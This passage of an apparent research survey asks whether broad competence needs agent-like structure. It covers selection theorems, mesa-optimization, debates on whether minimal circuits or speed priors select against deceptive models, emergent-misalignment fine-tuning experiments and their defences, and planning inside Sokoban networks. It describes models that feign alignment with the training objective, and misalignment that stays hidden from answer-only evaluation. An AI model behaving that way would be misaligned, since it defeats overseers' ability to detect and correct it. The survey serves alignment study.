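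Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state, and the proof shows that the test goals require little of an agent. An optimal agent can choose its first action and then wander at random, because it will eventually reach the right state and has no deadline. It reasons only at the first step, when it works out which of two totals is more likely. A system with a table of transition probabilities and a formula for these totals would pass without planning a route. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the goals rewarded speed.

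The extension also depends on how the experimenter states the goals. In Cifuentes's version, the goals refer to the true states of the environment, so an agent can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the environment at all. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, the best policy is identical whatever the transition probabilities are.

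*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only a low average shortfall over a set of test goals, rather than competence on every goal. The proof treats each goal as a bet between two outcomes. If one outcome has a 75% chance and the agent's shortfall on that bet is 10%, the agent can choose the less likely outcome with a probability of at most 15%. If the chances are 55% and 45%, the same shortfall allows it to favour either outcome, so near-even bets provide almost no information. A low average shortfall over many bets is still enough to recover an approximate world model.

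Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that uniform competence is the wrong assumption. They prove that a suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal will, at some depth, exceed any limit on its failure rate below 100%. They therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. Their procedure compares the agent's choices with the transition's true probability, so the experimenter must already know that probability to check the agent's world model.

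The limits on the error for p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1 compare as follows:

| Result | Agent | Depth 51 | Depth 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | never randomises, competent on all goals | 0.105 | 0.033 |
| Cifuentes | may randomise, competent on all goals | 0.189 | 0.046 |
| Lu and colleagues | never randomises, competent on goals about one transition | 0.043 | 0.032 |

The limit from Lu and colleagues hardly improves with further depth, because one of its terms depends only on the failure rate. Its advantage is at short depths, where real agents are more likely to be reliable.

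For a structural penalty, the most useful point from Lu and colleagues is that a world model can be partial. An agent can succeed even if its model is completely wrong about parts of the environment that its successful routes never use. Competence in a domain therefore requires a model of only the transitions that matter there. A network may still learn more than it must, and language models train on text about almost everything.

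### How much information a single task requires

The results so far concern agents that accept many different goals. An agent with only one goal can manage with far less information about its environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider a policy that is optimal for a single reward function in an environment with n states and m actions. They find that an observer who initially knows nothing about the transition probabilities learns exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment from seeing the policy.

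For 20 states and five actions, that comes to about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities. Recording one of five actions for each of 20 states also takes exactly 46 bits by the same calculation, so a lookup table with 20 entries contains all the information the theorem requires. Together with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, this suggests that the variety of an agent's goals, more than its skill at any one of them, forces it to have a detailed world model.

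An older theorem concerns information about the current state of the environment. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published it in 2004, and *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains it for researchers who study agents. Here, success means making the outcome more predictable. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits, and mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The theorem states that

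reduction in entropy ≤ best reduction by any blind policy + mutual information between state and action

A blind policy is one whose actions don't depend on the state. Earplugs are blind, since they reduce noise without any information about the sound. Noise-cancelling headphones do better because they record the incoming sound and play its inverse, so their output carries a lot of information about that sound.

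In the worked example, a computer picks five random bits and a player submits five bits. The computer prints 00000 if the two strings match and its own string otherwise. The player tries to make the printed string predictable. *Proof Explained* calculates that a blind player can reduce the entropy by at most one bit, whatever distribution the computer draws from. A player who sees the first four bits and guesses the fifth reduces it by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83, so that player must have at least 1.17 bits of information about the string. The player actually has four, so this lower bound can be loose.

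A system can have information about the state without having a model of how the environment works. A player who sees all five bits and always submits the opposite string has full information and achieves nothing. *Proof Explained* lists as future work a version of the theorem about knowledge of the environment's dynamics. Mutual information doesn't imply agency either, since noise-cancelling headphones satisfy the theorem very well and contain nothing resembling a planner with a choice of goals.

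### Why information is not yet structure

All these theorems constrain what someone could work out from a policy, but not how the system that produces the policy is organised. A lookup table of a general agent's choices, for example, would pass all the tests. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but explicitly do not claim that the agent uses it for planning. Harwood and colleagues likewise make no claim about the form of the model.

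Wentworth gives no credit for a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had agent-like structure. In *Selection Theorems*, the 2021 essay that gave this line of research its name, Wentworth wants to know what an agent's main parts are, how they connect to each other and to the environment, and how they correspond to the low-level system that implements them. A proof of equivalent behaviour doesn't establish how the parts connect or show an interpretability researcher where to look in a network.

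Equivalence can also be trivial. Richens and colleagues point out that a purely random policy can fit a description in terms of beliefs and preferences, though acting at random requires no world model. They make a similar criticism of the good regulator theorem, a well-known result from 1970. The theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, anything that controls a system well must always act the same way in the same state. A controller that takes one fixed action in every state meets that condition, so the theorem doesn't show that a good controller must be a model of the system, as it is supposed to. Their own result is stronger because it recovers the true transition probabilities, not just some set of beliefs that fits the behaviour.

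The theorems can come closer to establishing internal structure if they assume something about the inside of the system. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* does this by limiting program length, which excludes a pure table but still allows mixtures of storage and computation. For example, a program that squares the last digit of a whole number can compute the digit and then look up its square in a table with ten rows. The program is short and correct for every whole number, even though part of it is a table. A network could also mix stored responses with a little general computation, without having anything close to a separate planner.

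Nayebi's results on memory also constrain the agent's internal states. When the agent cannot see the full state of its environment, two histories that call for clearly different bets must leave it with different memories, or it would have to bet the same way after both. The results don't determine how the agent stores the difference, though. Nayebi proves that, under certain assumptions about minimal memory, any two nearly optimal agents must draw the same distinctions "up to invertible recoding", meaning that one agent's internal code may be any reversible translation of the other's.

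The world model can be reversibly translated into other codes, as premise 4 requires. A penalty on one code leaves every translation of it available, and all of them support the same performance. But the theorem doesn't show that a real network can compute and use every translation equally easily, and one that was hard enough to compute or use would raise the task loss.

Language models make it especially unlikely that competent generalization requires a separate world model. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that, depending on the text so far, the next words may describe what someone does, what follows from an action, or which action led to a known result. A single network trained on all three can support both prediction and choice without separate parts for each. Flint's agent without a stored world model showed that combining the two is possible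 in principle, and ordinary language-model training gives at least some reason to expect it.

### Whether gradient descent selects for search

The theorems establish almost nothing about planners, so the case for a learned planner depends on what gradient descent tends to find. Some alignment researchers doubt that it favours search at all, mainly because of the computation search requires. A short search program can produce complex behaviour, but it can take an enormous amount of time to run. A standard network does a fixed number of steps per output, so any steps it uses to compare options can't be used for better rules of thumb. Gradient descent also favours short descriptions for their own sake much less than human programmers do.

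Another argument, suggested in a comment on *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, is that gradient descent pushes networks towards many local solutions. Gradient descent makes the changes that most improve performance on the current examples, so it may pass over a change that helps little on each example but would be valuable across a wide range of situations. Evolution, by contrast, tries random changes and keeps the ones that help over a lifetime. The comment's author admits that the idea is unpolished.

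Hubinger and colleagues raise a related difficulty with their own prediction. Gradient descent can reach a search process only if performance improves more or less steadily along the way. A search algorithm may not help until most of its parts are in place, because a way to generate plans is of little use without a way to compare them. If so, training could miss a search process that would perform very well once complete.

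Defenders of premise 1 reply that these arguments rely on too narrow a definition of search. People who solve hard problems rarely list thousands of options. They break the problem into parts, borrow methods from similar problems and compare a few plans. If search means any process that accepts problems from a broad class and returns good solutions, as in Wentworth's definition of a planner, it need not use much computation. Sceptics answer that this definition also covers methods that calculate the solution directly without considering alternatives, such as the standard procedure for solving linear equations.

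This dispute is partly about terminology, but it matters for penalties. A measure that looks for a list of candidate plans would detect the narrow kind of search but miss the broad kind, which is the kind that would let a model perform competently in new domains.

The defenders also argue that the inventors of the steam engine couldn't have relied on stored rules of thumb, because they didn't have generations of trial and error with steam engines behind them. Sceptics respond that humans owe much of their success to language and imitation, which let them build up knowledge over centuries. Both can be true, since accumulated knowledge makes each new search shorter. Learned rules of thumb could likewise reduce the number of options worth comparing in a network. A trained network may well contain both search and rules of thumb, and then the useful question is how much of its competence in unfamiliar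 situations depends on the search.

The argument from computation has also weakened as models have changed. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that a network able to save and recall intermediate results would be more likely to develop search, because it would have more time to finish its calculations. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can do this, so a limit of, say, 100 layers applies to each word it writes but not to the whole chain of reasoning.

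Richens and colleagues cite work that found signs of planning in networks not designed to plan, so gradient descent can produce learned search at least sometimes. Both sides of the dispute can accept this, because the sceptics claim only that training doesn't especially favour learned search.

### Three readings of the premise

"Tends to come with" can mean three different things, and they lead to different predictions about a structural penalty.

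If competent generalization strictly requires agent-like structure, then with an accurate penalty, raising λ would lower both the structure score and performance on varied tasks. Model B, the disguised planner from the invented example, would not exist, and the objection would fail at premise 4. The penalty would then do what its supporters want, but the loss of competence would grow with the variety of the tasks.

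None of the theorems supports this reading, and lookup tables are a counterexample if size is unlimited. The theorem Altair hopes for in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* could establish something close to it for networks of limited size and running time.

If competence requires only information about the environment, the network keeps that information in some form for as long as it stays competent. Suppose a developer penalises a readable map of the environment until a probe finds nothing, and the agent still has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 501. By Theorem 1, a transition probability of 0.5 could still be recovered to within 0.033 from the agent's choices alone. The probe would then have found nothing only because the information had moved to a form it couldn't read.

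This reading predicts that the structure score will fall, performance will hold steady, and a new probe or a behavioural test will still recover the information. Performance would drop only if the penalty affected the information in every form. The theorems support this reading well for world models, at least for agents that can pursue many multi-step goals in small environments. They don't support it for the other two parts of agent-like structure, a planner and a goal of the agent's own. Cifuentes's proof shows that an agent can pass the tests without a planner, and the experimenter supplies the goals, so the tests don't measure whether the agent has its own.

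If agent-like structure is common but not necessary, because gradient descent usually finds it first or most easily, a penalty will lead training to a substitute. For planners, this is the most defensible reading while the dispute over search remains unsettled. If it is correct, the structure score should fall while in-domain performance holds up, but the model may or may not generalize less broadly. The substitute could be a collection of rules that works only within the training domain, as the developer wanted, like model C in the invented example. It could also be another general method that the measure doesn't recognise, like model B. The structure score and the training loss may be the same in both cases, so the developer would have to test the model out of domain to distinguish them.

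## What general regularization selects for

When a narrow solution and a broad one fit the training data about equally well, regularization helps determine which one training finds. Developers already use several kinds of regularization that do not refer to planners, world models or goals. A structural penalty would act alongside these, so it would have to outweigh them if they favour broad solutions and would be less necessary if they favour narrow ones.

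Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and learns a restricted change that is added to them. In a layer with a 5,000 by 5,000 grid of parameters, an ordinary update can alter all 25 million independently. A rank-1 LoRA update multiplies a column of 5,000 numbers by a row of 5,000, so training sets only 10,000 numbers. A rank-32 update is the sum of 32 such products.

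A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty acts on the model's outputs, keeping the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the original model's. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Suppose the original model gives two possible next words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the fine-tuned model gives each 50%. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

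Theorists have also studied penalties on the length and running time of the program that a network implements. Nobody can calculate either exactly for a large network, but real networks face similar pressures, since a limited number of parameters favours compact solutions and a limited number of layers favours quick ones.

### Short programs and fast programs

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues predicted that penalising description length would favour learned search and that penalising running time would disfavour it. They reasoned that search is a compressed way to represent choices, because a network that searches needs to encode only how to find a good action, while a network without search has to encode the actions themselves or rules that produce them.

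Their example is a network that must output a path through one long, complicated maze. It could store every turn or contain a general method for finding paths. If the route passes 5,000 junctions with two exits each, the list of turns takes 5,000 bits. A path-finding program might take, say, 2,000 bits, and its length doesn't grow with the maze. A strong enough penalty on length therefore selects the program, which can also solve every other maze, even though training contained only one.

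So a penalty on length can produce overly broad competence from a completely narrow task. A penalty on time favours the other network instead, because it only reads out its list, while the path-finding program has to explore dead ends.

Hubinger and colleagues expected almost every training method to favour simplicity to some degree. Explicit penalties such as weight decay contribute to this, although small parameters are only a rough proxy for a short program. Neural networks also tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty, and a network of limited size has to compress what it learns to perform well. Compression only helps when the task has a common pattern. A chess program can use one search method in a vast number of positions, whereas a network trained to label random noise can do little except memorise.

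### Minimal circuits

If penalising time disfavours search, an extreme version of the penalty might eliminate dangerous kinds of search. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised this possibility in *Open question* (2018), which concerns boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates without loops. A program can repeat one line a million times, but a circuit needs separate gates for every repetition. The smallest circuit for a problem is therefore the one that does the least computation, which may be very different from the one with the shortest description.

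Christiano worried about a system that has its own goal and predicts well only because doing so serves that goal. Such a system has to work out whether to predict well. During training the answer is always yes, so a circuit that skipped this reasoning would be smaller and predict just as well. This suggests that the smallest circuit never contains such a system.

This intuition is hard to prove. The natural proof would show how to cut the unwanted reasoning out of any circuit that contains it, but that reasoning may be so entangled with the useful computation that no efficient procedure can separate them. Christiano suspected that the smallest circuits were safe, but thought the question mattered mainly for the ideas it might lead to, since almost all realistic training strongly favours simplicity. Hubinger and colleagues later made a stronger conjecture, that neither the smallest nor the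 shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

Evan Hubinger then argued against Christiano's suspicion in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Suppose a circuit receives some labelled images and must classify a new image in the same way. If it has to handle enough different sets of labels, storing an answer for each takes more gates than building in a learning procedure. The smallest circuit then contains a fast learning procedure, but the time penalty does not make that procedure choose fast models. If the procedure prefers simple models, and one of those has a harmful goal, the smallest circuit will run that model.

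One reader noted that Hubinger's formal proof doesn't use any property of deception. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks behaves badly on one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves badly. The claim that such a set of tasks exists rests on the informal argument about learning. Another reader doubted that argument, because the fastest circuit could identify the task and apply a good ready-made rule without learning anything. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. For a large enough set of such functions, it is hard to see what would be faster than a procedure like gradient descent.

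Real training puts pressure on both description length and computation time, and *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that this combination can select against deception. It compares two systems that both search for good actions. The first has a very simple goal of its own and works out on every run that it should pursue the training objective for now. The second stores something close to the training objective, which makes its description slightly longer but avoids that repeated reasoning. A strong enough time penalty favours the second system. Even if this is right, that system is still a general searcher, so the penalty selects for a better goal but not for narrower competence.

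A strong time penalty may also reduce performance. As networks grow, their performance on new data often improves, gets worse around the size at which they can just fit all the training data, and then improves again. If smaller networks count as faster, the fastest network that fits the data will be about the worst size. The same learning problem also remains, according to a review of the debate called *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, because pressure for simplicity and pressure for speed both select systems that learn as they run when tasks are varied enough and models are large enough.

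Some critics reject this whole approach because gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and running time are fixed, rather than choosing among programs of different lengths and running times. Hubinger replies that the analysis also works for algorithms of a fixed size. Even if he is right, the theory predicts only the direction of each pressure, and experiments are needed to measure its strength.

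### Why fine-tuning finds the broad solution

Emergent misalignment lets researchers compare a narrow solution with a broad one on the same training data. Anna Soligo and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They fine-tuned a 48-layer language model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

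It was surprisingly hard to make the model give bad medical advice without also making it broadly misaligned. The researchers first mixed in good advice from other fields, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. The broad misalignment disappeared only when about a twelfth of the examples were bad, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

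A KL penalty on other fields did work. For each medical question, a language model wrote a parallel question in a field such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. Training then minimised

loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model in other fields

The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, and gradient descent can find it, but only with a penalty on the model's behaviour outside the training domain.

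Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and broad solutions to find out why training doesn't produce the narrow one by itself. They tested a single vector added to the activations at layer 24, a rank-1 LoRA update and a rank-32 LoRA update. They measured efficiency by scaling each learned change up and down and recording the training loss at every size. The broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, usually with a smaller change to the model.

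They measured stability by mixing noise into the learned change:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

Here x is the learned change, y is random noise at right angles to it, and ε sets the proportion of noise. The narrow solution's loss rose faster than the broad solution's at every noise level in all three set-ups. Finally, narrow models went back to the broad solution when training on the bad medical advice continued without the KL penalty.

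These results suggest that weight decay would, if anything, favour broad misalignment. It penalises large parameters, and the broad solution fits the data better with a smaller change. The same probably applies to other regularization that rewards small or robust changes.

The broad solution has a lower loss even though both solutions give bad medical advice and the training data contain nothing else. One explanation is that a narrow model needs an internal test for whether a question is medical, and its loss rises sharply when the test fails. Suppose a broad model always gives the bad answer a probability of 80%. Its average loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. A narrow model recognises 95% of medical questions and gives the bad answer 85% on those, but only 1% on the questions it misses. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 80.8%, but its average loss is 0.95 × 0.16 + 0.05 × 4.61 = 0.38. Most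 of that loss comes from the 5% of questions it misses.

A sceptic replied that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and could treat doubtful cases as medical without praising dictators. Another suggestion is that a change that applies to every prompt takes less data to learn than one that depends on the prompt. Soligo and colleagues also found that the direction for general misalignment affects the model's predictions on pre-training text more than the narrow direction does. This fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning draws on a representation the model already had. It is still unclear why pre-training produces such a representation.

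The experiment bears on the objection to structural penalties because a weaker KL penalty hid broad misalignment in some models without removing it. These models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the learned change. They had learned the broad solution just too weakly for it to affect their answers. A stronger penalty removed the hidden misalignment. A developer who tested only the finished model's answers would have measured 0% misalignment in both cases.

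Varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, doesn't seem to help either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate again to push training towards a different solution. They looked for any run that was clearly better aligned than another despite having a lower training loss. The differences they found shrank as they tested more questions, as chance differences would. They tested only one model and one data set, so the result doesn't rule out that other schedules could find a narrow solution.

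### How closely breadth follows learning

Regularization could still be useful if it reduced the spread of a trait more than the learning of it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues tested this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), using five models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports, and separately on answers that flatter the user's mistaken beliefs. They then compared how often the models gave such answers in the training domain with how often they did so in others, like cooking and DIY.

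The two rates follow a straight line after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The relation is

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

where α is the intercept and β is the slope. A shallower slope means that further learning in the training domain spreads less. For each pair of domains, the runs of all five models lay close to the same line. As a harder test, Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's results from a line fitted to the other four. For dangerous advice, the typical error was about ten percentage points. Some predictions were much worse, especially for one model whose out-of-domain rates hardly changed.

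Ordinary regularization mostly moved models along the line relating misbehaviour elsewhere to how much of the trained behaviour they had learned. They misbehaved less elsewhere because they had learned less. On Qwen2.5-14B, the most thoroughly tested model, slopes differed by at most 0.13, both between LoRA and full fine-tuning and across weight-decay settings.

The weight decay result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the decay could hardly have changed the solution much. Over a standard run of 128 training steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, even the strongest weight decay tested would shrink the parameters by only about 0.1%. Heavier weight decay over a longer run might do more. The LoRA result is more informative, because rank 1 is a severe restriction and the slope still stayed close to that of full fine-tuning.

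The choice of layers to train did change the slope. The slope for DIY advice was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only the first three layers on medical advice, and 0.37 when they fine-tuned only the last three. Training only the last three layers gave the shallower slope in all ten pairs of domains for dangerous advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models.

Converting an in-domain rate into an out-of-domain rate also requires an intercept. Suppose the original model gives dangerous advice 1% of the time in both domains, and both lines pass through this point. The intercepts are then −0.86 for the first three layers and −1.47 for the last three. An in-domain rate of 90% has a probit value of 1.28. For the first three layers, −0.86 + 0.63 × 1.28 = −0.05, which corresponds to an out-of-domain rate of 48%. For the last three, −1.47 + 0.37 × 1.28 = −1.00, which corresponds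 to 16%.

| In-domain rate (medical) | DIY rate, first three layers trained | DIY rate, last three layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 7% |
| 90% | 48% | 16% |

If the original model's rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, the figures in the bottom row would be 37% and 7%. The exact numbers depend on the assumed rate, but the gap remains large.

By the same calculation, lowering the slope by 0.13, from 0.63 to 0.50, would reduce the DIY rate from 48% to 30%. So the LoRA and weight-decay results don't rule out a moderate effect in some domains. But 0.13 was the largest difference in any domain, whereas training only the last three layers of the same model lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with full fine-tuning.

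Mukherjee and colleagues confirmed the effect of layer depth without a fitted line, by directly comparing pairs of runs whose in-domain rates of dangerous advice differed by at most two percentage points. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only two points, largely because many of these models had hardly learned the behaviour. The median reduction was 28 points when both models gave dangerous advice at least half the time in the training domain.

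There are reasons for caution about training later layers as a defence. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers were trained, so the method doesn't work for every trait. It also seems to narrow useful skills. In a model fine-tuned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training later layers weakened the link between its score on those passages and its scores on other kinds of text and in other languages.

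The cause of the depth effect is unknown. One guess is that early or middle layers contain the concepts that carry a trait across domains. The researchers tested this by adding a direction for unsafe advice to the activations of one layer at a time. The direction had the most effect in the middle layers, but the slope didn't fall steadily with depth as it did in fine-tuning.

### Keeping outputs close to the original

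Soligo and colleagues knew which domains they wanted to protect, but a company that lets customers fine-tune its models needs a defence that works whatever the customer's domain. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several candidates, including a KL penalty on the customer's own training data and a penalty on changes in the model's activations. They also tried mixing in a small number of safe examples, chosen because a misaligned model predicted them much less well than an aligned model did.

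These results come from a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and from a separate test of whether each defence lets a model learn a harmless but unfamiliar task. The task was algebra with the operators' meanings swapped.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, medical questions | Correct answers, swapped operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
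| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Penalty on activation changes | 20.2% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| 5% selected safe examples | 1.5% | 52.4% | 36.1% |

Most of the figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. But the KL penalty clearly did more than slow learning. If it had only moved the model along a line with a slope of 1, the drop in bad medical advice from 51.7% to 35.8% would have reduced misalignment on general questions to about 10%, but it fell to 1.6%.

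But the KL penalty completely prevented the model from learning the algebra task, including two harder versions of it. The original model gives almost no probability to the right answers under the new rules, so learning them requires a large divergence from that model. The same penalty didn't prevent a model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, where it scored 44.6%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 90.7% to 87.7%. Kaczér and colleagues therefore leave open how much it would hurt performance on realistic tasks.

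The penalty on activation changes is the closest of these defences to a structural penalty, and it had almost no effect. This result covers only one such penalty at one strength, applied to every fifth layer, and it penalises any change in the activations rather than agent-like structure in particular. Still, it shows that acting on a network's internals does not automatically work better than acting on its outputs.

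Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods under a different restriction, assuming that developers have a small set of examples of good behaviour that doesn't cover all the situations where a trait might spread. One of their tests again used bad medical advice, with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Adding these to the training data taught the model to behave well on those examples but not in general, and giving the examples enough weight to prevent misalignment made the model worse at the task. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better balance between preventing misalignment and performing well on the task. It also did better than more complicated methods, including one that kept the internal activations close to the original model's.

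The other test trained a small model in a harmless skill, finding greatest common divisors. In the training data, users sometimes proposed an answer, and it was always right. The model got better at this skill and at a related operation that was not in the data. The same examples also made it more likely to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medicine, although it could give the right answers.

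To limit the flattery, Azarbal and colleagues added examples in which the assistant corrected users about capital cities. These did little to limit flattery in more distant subjects, and only examples about greatest common divisors protected the model's answers on that topic. All seven methods showed some trade-off between capability and alignment. The flattery results varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of methods for flattery is uncertain.

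The KL penalty behaves differently in these studies partly because the researchers applied it to different data. When applied to the customer's own examples, it resists the change the customer is paying for. Applying it to other examples leaves the model free to change in the training domain and directly limits how broadly that change generalizes, but the penalty can only cover situations the developer thought to include.

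### The criticism that emergent misalignment is brittle

These experiments would mean less if emergent misalignment were an accident of how researchers built their data sets. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the misaligned model, and further bad advice didn't bring the misalignment back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again.

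Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work implied. But response length explains the rapid cure, not the original misalignment, which they reproduced. They also used only one model and mainly one data set. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on real answers from an online chemistry forum, so the effect isn't limited to data written by language models. Oddly, even the answers with the most votes caused some misalignment, though the most unpopular answers caused more.

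The criticism only slightly weakens the comparison between narrow and broad solutions, because both came from training on the same bad medical advice. It also has little effect on the layer-depth finding, where the training examples were identical too. It matters more for defences that add good examples, since the length or style of those examples might explain part of the defences' success. A fair test would use good examples that match the harmful ones in length and style.

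The format of the training data affects how misaligned a model becomes, as well as how well cures work. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Writing the content as code instead of advice cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also found that there may be more than one broad solution. The directions for misalignment were similar in models trained on medical and financial advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. Between medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. The finding that the broad solution is more efficient may therefore not carry over from medical advice to code.

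The percentages are less reliable than the comparisons between methods. Mukherjee and colleagues applied two sets of criteria to the same 547,156 answers, and 25.4% were unsafe by their own criteria but only 4.3% by those from the original work on emergent misalignment. But the slope for full fine-tuning stayed between about 0.56 and 0.70 whichever judge and criteria they used, and training the last layers always gave a shallower slope than training the first ones.

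## Restricting the architecture and searching over architectures

Regularization influences which solution training finds within a given network. Developers can also limit what the network can compute by leaving out the parts that a search process would need. They would then not need to measure agent-like structure during training. But this only works if search requires the missing parts and the network can't build substitutes for them.

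Hubinger and colleagues described several design features that they expected to affect whether search develops. The most general is algorithmic range, the number of different algorithms the network could learn. A lookup table has a very small range and can never be a mesa-optimizer. Recurrent networks, which pass information from one step of a task to the next, have a much larger range. Their memory also gives a search more time to finish.

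They also suggested building a search algorithm into the system by hand, so that the network only has to learn the objective. The stronger the built-in search, the less the network would gain from developing its own.

Hubinger and colleagues' last consideration applies when a process selects designs instead of individual parameters. Evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, so a fairly short description has to produce a complicated organ. They call this bottleneck an information funnel and expect it to favour compressed solutions such as search. Gradient descent sets every parameter directly, so it has no such funnel. They think one might appear if a system learned a single method for designing networks that had to work on many different problems.

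In 2019 these were only predictions, and Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems than existed then. Researchers have since found good evidence of planning inside fairly small game-playing networks.

### Sokoban networks with no planning module

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train networks to play Sokoban. Their main design, the DRC, has three layers with memory, applies the same small filters at every square, and runs through its layers three times before each move. It has no planning module or separate model of the game.

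They compared the DRC with other general-purpose networks and with three designs that imitate planning algorithms. The table gives the percentage of test levels each network solved.

| Network | Built-in planning structure | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | none | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, no memory) | none | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | none | 25% | 92% |
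| I2A | forward simulation | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a spatial layout | none | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | dynamic programming | 12% | 56% |

Three of the four general-purpose networks beat every network that had a planning module, so leaving the module out did not prevent competence. The DRC also behaved as if it planned. When Guez and colleagues forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The LSTM without a spatial layout also has memory but gained nothing from the extra time, so memory alone was not enough to produce the improvement.

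Limiting depth and repetition did narrow generalization. Guez and colleagues compared the full DRC with a version that has one layer and runs through it once per move. When they trained both on only 10,000 levels, the full DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, and the small one's was 33.5 points lower. On levels with seven boxes instead of the usual four, the full DRC lost 3.5% of its performance and the small one lost 18.5%. This is some of the best evidence that restricting an architecture can narrow generalization, but the restriction also made the network much worse at new levels of the ordinary kind, which a developer would want it to solve.

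Extra layers can also replace repeated passes. A version with nine layers and a single pass learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 91.5% for the version with three layers and three passes. A ban on repeated passes would therefore not have reduced final performance.

### Reading and changing the plans

Good play and a benefit from extra time could both come from something other than planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each prediction used only the 32 activations at that square. The probes did far better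 than similar ones trained on the board itself, so most of the information about future moves came from the network's processing.

Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, with some changing course after running into an obstacle. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the routes became steadily better predictions of what it went on to do.

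To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the same result. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its direction for the long route's first move to the activations where that route began. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole level the long way. In the final layer, this worked in 98.8% of cases for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% using directions from untrained probes. Interventions on box routes in the first layer had the weakest result, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for untrained probes.

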